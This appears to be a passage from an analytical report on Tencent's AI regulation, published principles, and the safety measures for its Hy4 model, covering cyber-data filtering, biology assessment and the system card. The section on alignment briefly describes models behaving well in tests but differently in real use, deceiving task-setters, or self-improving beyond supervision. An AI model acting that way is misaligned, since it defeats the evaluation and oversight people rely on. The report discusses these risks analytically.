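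An unfinished model explains the months before August much better than caution does. Tencent had nothing to demonstrate when Baidu did and was still describing internal tests in August, which fits Ma's later remark about finally keeping pace. The approval process then hid most of the delay. Caution may have contributed, but every event in the timeline can be explained without it.

### Yuanbao's registration and the regulators

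Yuanbao, Tencent's main consumer chatbot, uses more than one model. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Tencent began letting selected users choose between DeepSeek and Tencent's own reasoning model. Yuanbao now also offers a preview of Hy4.

Tencent could put Yuanbao through the full filing. Because Hunyuan already had approval and DeepSeek had its own filings, it could instead use the simpler registration for apps that run on a filed model. That registration covers public services that reach the model "through an API or other means", according to the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It is unclear which route Tencent took, or whether adding DeepSeek required a new registration. An app registered this way must display its details prominently or on its product page, so users should be able to check.

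Other parts of Tencent have used the simpler route, registration. Sabio lists a singing and songwriting model from Tencent Music among the apps registered in May and June 2026. Full filings are still more common. China had 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Sabio gives totals of 988 filed services and 598 registered apps for the end of June 2026.

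Regulators have at least once told Yuanbao to inspect itself and get better at recognising and blocking material harmful to minors. They gave the same instruction to ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qianwen and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan (Ernie Bot) during the second phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, which the CAC reported on 2 September 2026. The campaign had by then removed more than 5.61 million items of illegal content across the country, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). An instruction to self-inspect is much milder than a suspension, and officials gave it to the most prominent chatbots together, so it does not suggest that Yuanbao was unusually bad.

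An earlier notice, in May 2025, accused 35 apps of collecting personal data illegally. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) names two chatbots from Tencent's competitors but does not mention Yuanbao. Tencent was still connected to the case because inspectors had found the apps on Yingyongbao, its app store.

Yuanbao is not known to have been fined or suspended. Its larger setback was commercial. In November 2026, Lau said Tencent had substantially cut spending on the app because it had been less successful than the company expected, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

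## Tencent on content safety, socialist values and AI risk

Chinese law requires Yuanbao and every other public AI service to uphold the core socialist values, regardless of the company's own views. Tencent has more freedom in describing its approach to AI safety. Its published principles and its safety statement for Hy4, the model it released in November 2026, focus on privacy, misuse, hacking and biological weapons.

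### The Responsible AI Principles

Tencent has published five Responsible AI Principles. They are short, and most of them overlap with something Chinese law already requires.

| Tencent's principle | Nearest legal duty |
|---|---|
| AI should always serve humanity, in line with "Tech for Good" | None |
| Manage risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and prevent misuse | Lawful training data, a legal basis for using personal information, action against users who break the law |
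| Identify and handle risks during development, deployment and operation, partly by setting "safety red lines" | Security assessment before launch; correcting and reporting illegal output |
| Tell users what AI can and cannot do, with explanations or identifiers | Labels on AI-generated material |
| Work with others on technical standards and responsible use | None |

The third principle could be the most important, but Tencent doesn't name any of the red lines. An AI safety researcher would probably take "red line" to mean a dangerous ability that no model should have, while in Chinese politics it often means a forbidden subject. Tencent also doesn't give thresholds, say who decides whether a model has crossed a line, or say whether it would then withhold the model, so outsiders would find it very hard to show that the company had broken this principle. Ma was just as general in 2025, when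 he wrote that AI needed governance and self-restraint.

The English text does not mention the core socialist values or any political content. Tencent chose what to include, so the omission reflects how it wants to present itself, at least to readers of English, many of whom are presumably foreign investors and customers. The omission does not show that Tencent objects to the values.

A user agreement is much weaker evidence of Tencent's views than a speech or research paper in which the company volunteered them. Officials see the agreement when a company files a model, so a company that tells users to respect the core socialist values is probably just doing what the regulator expects.

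### Removing hacking from Hy4's training data

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Unlike earlier flagship models in the series, it can interpret images and operate a computer through the screen. Tencent trained it on limited cybersecurity data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The company filtered out three kinds of content:

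- exploit development, which means writing code that uses a software flaw to break into a system;
- reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code;
- penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weak points.

It kept data on repairing flaws and on producing proofs of concept, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026).

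Tencent calls the data it kept defensive, but the line between defensive and offensive data is partly arbitrary. A proof of concept shows that an attacker could use a flaw, so it is often a simple exploit. Defenders need one to confirm that the flaw is real and that the repair works, but attackers can develop it further. Reverse engineering, on the other hand, is routine work for people who analyse malware. Tencent has probably given up some defensive ability and kept some offensive ability.

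Accounts of the result also differ. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reported that Tencent had removed Hy4's hacking abilities, while 智东西 reported more cautiously that the developers had tried to avoid increasing them. The second account is easier to believe, because a model that programs well and can work through long tasks will be able to piece together some attacks from general knowledge, and no filter catches everything. Only tests of the finished model can show how much hacking ability remained.

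Filtering still makes sense for a company that intends to publish its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. When Tencent runs Hy4 on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded the weights, Tencent can't do this, and they can remove the model's trained refusals with fairly little further training. Restoring missing knowledge usually takes more data and effort, but the data is not scarce, and Tencent has made modification easy. It released Hy4 with fine-tuning resources under a licence that allows changes and commercial use, as described in TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). It also published the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026).

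The filtering appears to have been voluntary, since none of the 31 risks in China's content safety standard is specifically about a model's ability to hack. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had also limited the offensive abilities of its newest model in October. Reuters linked Tencent's decision to a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world.

### The same methods for politics and safety

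AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Conforming to China's political rules is a narrower task, which is to avoid certain outputs. Developers can use the same methods for both.

Developers can start by screening the training data. Chinese developers have to screen theirs for illegal content, including political content, and Tencent used the same kind of screening to remove attack techniques from Hy4's data. Developers can then train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for the answers that reviewers prefer. Reviewers may prefer a refusal when someone asks how to culture a pathogen or asks about a banned political subject, and the training works the same way in both cases. Finally, developers can put a separate classifier between the model and the user to block what the earlier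 steps miss.

The two aims differ more in how they can be tested. An official can ask a model a thousand political questions and count the bad answers. Alignment is harder to test this way, because a model might behave well in a test but differently in real use, or complete a task by deceiving the person who set it. The aims can also conflict. A model that gives a false account of a historical event to satisfy the censors follows the rules but is less honest with its user.

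Tencent measures some kinds of honesty in its models. In its internal tests, Hy4 made up information 7.2 percent of the time, down from 12.95 percent for the preview version, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1 to 5.6 percent (Tencent, 2026). These figures come from work on searching for and checking information, so they don't show how Hy4 handles political questions.

A reviewer at 智东西 with early access to Hy4 asked it to make a presentation from a company's financial documents. When a regional block stopped it from downloading one of them, Hy4 searched for the information elsewhere and noted the problem in its answer instead of inventing the contents. The reviewer also found that it rarely took actions on its own initiative. Alignment researchers want this sort of behaviour, which has nothing to do with socialist values, but a handful of office tasks is a very small test.

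Because Hy4's weights are public, Tencent's method of restricting political answers also affects who encounters the restriction. A keyword filter or classifier that blocks Yuanbao's answers stays on Tencent's servers, but a refusal trained into Hy4 reaches everyone who downloads the model, including people in countries where the Interim Measures do not apply. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking Yuanbao and a downloaded copy of Hy4 the same questions. Tests of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models cannot show which method Tencent uses, because each company trains and filters its models differently.

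### Biology and Yao Shunyu's warning

For biology, Tencent relied on an assessment of Hy4's capabilities, in which internal experts examined records of the model's work step by step. According to 智东西, they found that it had a good grasp of basic biology but a limited ability to turn this into workable experimental protocols. It was also clearly behind the leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Tencent found no sign that Hy4 would make biological or chemical attacks significantly easier. BigGo Finance reported that the company considered Hy4 far below high-risk thresholds.

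This is worth examining because textbook knowledge of pathogens is easy to find, while practical laboratory skill is much rarer. But the coverage of the launch does not define the thresholds or give the number of experts and tasks. Tencent disclosed far more about Hy4's commercial abilities. It reported using 213 professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, and 579 tasks in a blind test of financial work (Tencent, 2026). For the earlier preview, 163 internal experts compared answers on 203 engineering tasks, according to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*.

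Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, does not expect biology to remain a low risk. At a science symposium that BigGo Finance covered on 9 November, he warned that AI would become capable enough at hacking and biology to do real harm. He urged all Chinese AI companies, and all companies that publish their models, to take this seriously, and suggested that biology might be harder to manage than hacking. His warning is much more specific than the "huge pain" in Ma's 2023 preface. But Yao shared some of Ma's outlook, since he considered the social and organisational problems harder than the technical ones.

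Yao also described plans for an autonomous laboratory that could run complex experiments from start to finish. The laboratory would need AI that is good at turning knowledge into working experiments, whereas Tencent's reassurance about Hy4 depends on that model being poor at this. If the laboratory succeeded, Tencent would probably have to reconsider whether it could safely publish the weights of the model involved.

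Yao argued that publishing model weights can help strengthen defences. American companies such as Anthropic have argued that the most advanced models must stay closed to prevent serious harm. Yao's argument is stronger for software than for biology. If an open model finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can often repair it within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. His view that biology is harder to manage therefore counts against open models in that field.

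How soon this will matter depends partly on how far behind Tencent is. Yao said that the gap between Chinese and American models was not large, but Tencent's launch post for Hy4 acknowledged a considerable gap with the best closed models, especially on its hardest internal tests of mathematics, long programming projects and other skills. Both can be true if the gap is wide on difficult tasks but amounts to only months of progress. In that case, Hy4's weakness in biology is little reassurance about its successors.

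Along with Huawei, Alibaba and others, Tencent also helped to draft a report on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, which was presented at the World Internet Conference in early November. The report warned of major public health risks as AI gets better at tasks such as designing pathogens, but helping to draft it does not commit Tencent to holding back a model. Tencent's role in the report fits its fifth principle, on industry collaboration, better than its absence from the drafting lists of both content safety standards does.

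Tencent's attention to biology also suited the Chinese government, whose officials were expressing similar concerns. In October Li Chijiang, the country's disarmament ambassador, told the United Nations that combining AI with biological and chemical technology was making terrorist attacks easier to carry out.

Tencent presented another possible risk, AI that improves itself, mainly as an achievement. It described Hy4 as "advancing into the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning that the model helps to develop other models (Tencent, 2026). Hy4 found bottlenecks in the system that Tencent uses to train smaller models of the same design, and its changes raised training throughput by 20.1 percent. Many safety researchers worry that AI could eventually improve itself faster than people can supervise it, though a faster training system is a long way from that. Tencent put this work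 under scientific research and focused the safety part of its announcement on hacking and biology.

### The system card

When it launched Hy4, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". Both appeared on 20 November. According to 凤凰网, the system card sets out Hy4's safety evaluation methods, test results and known risks. Tencent said the card continued its practice of publishing safety information with its models.

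Tencent kept its promise, but people had been able to use Hy4 through Tencent Cloud, Yuanbao and other services since 4 November, 16 days before they could read the safety results. Tencent released the card and the weights together, so outside experts could not criticise the results before the weights came out, and Tencent cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Experts' criticism can still influence how Tencent tests its next model.

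The Interim Measures do not require a public system card, but Tencent said its card for Hy4 would cover the model's cyber and biological evaluations. It thus agreed to publish results on two dangers for which the content safety standard sets no specific test. The results of the required political tests, however, stay with the company and the regulator under the filing system.
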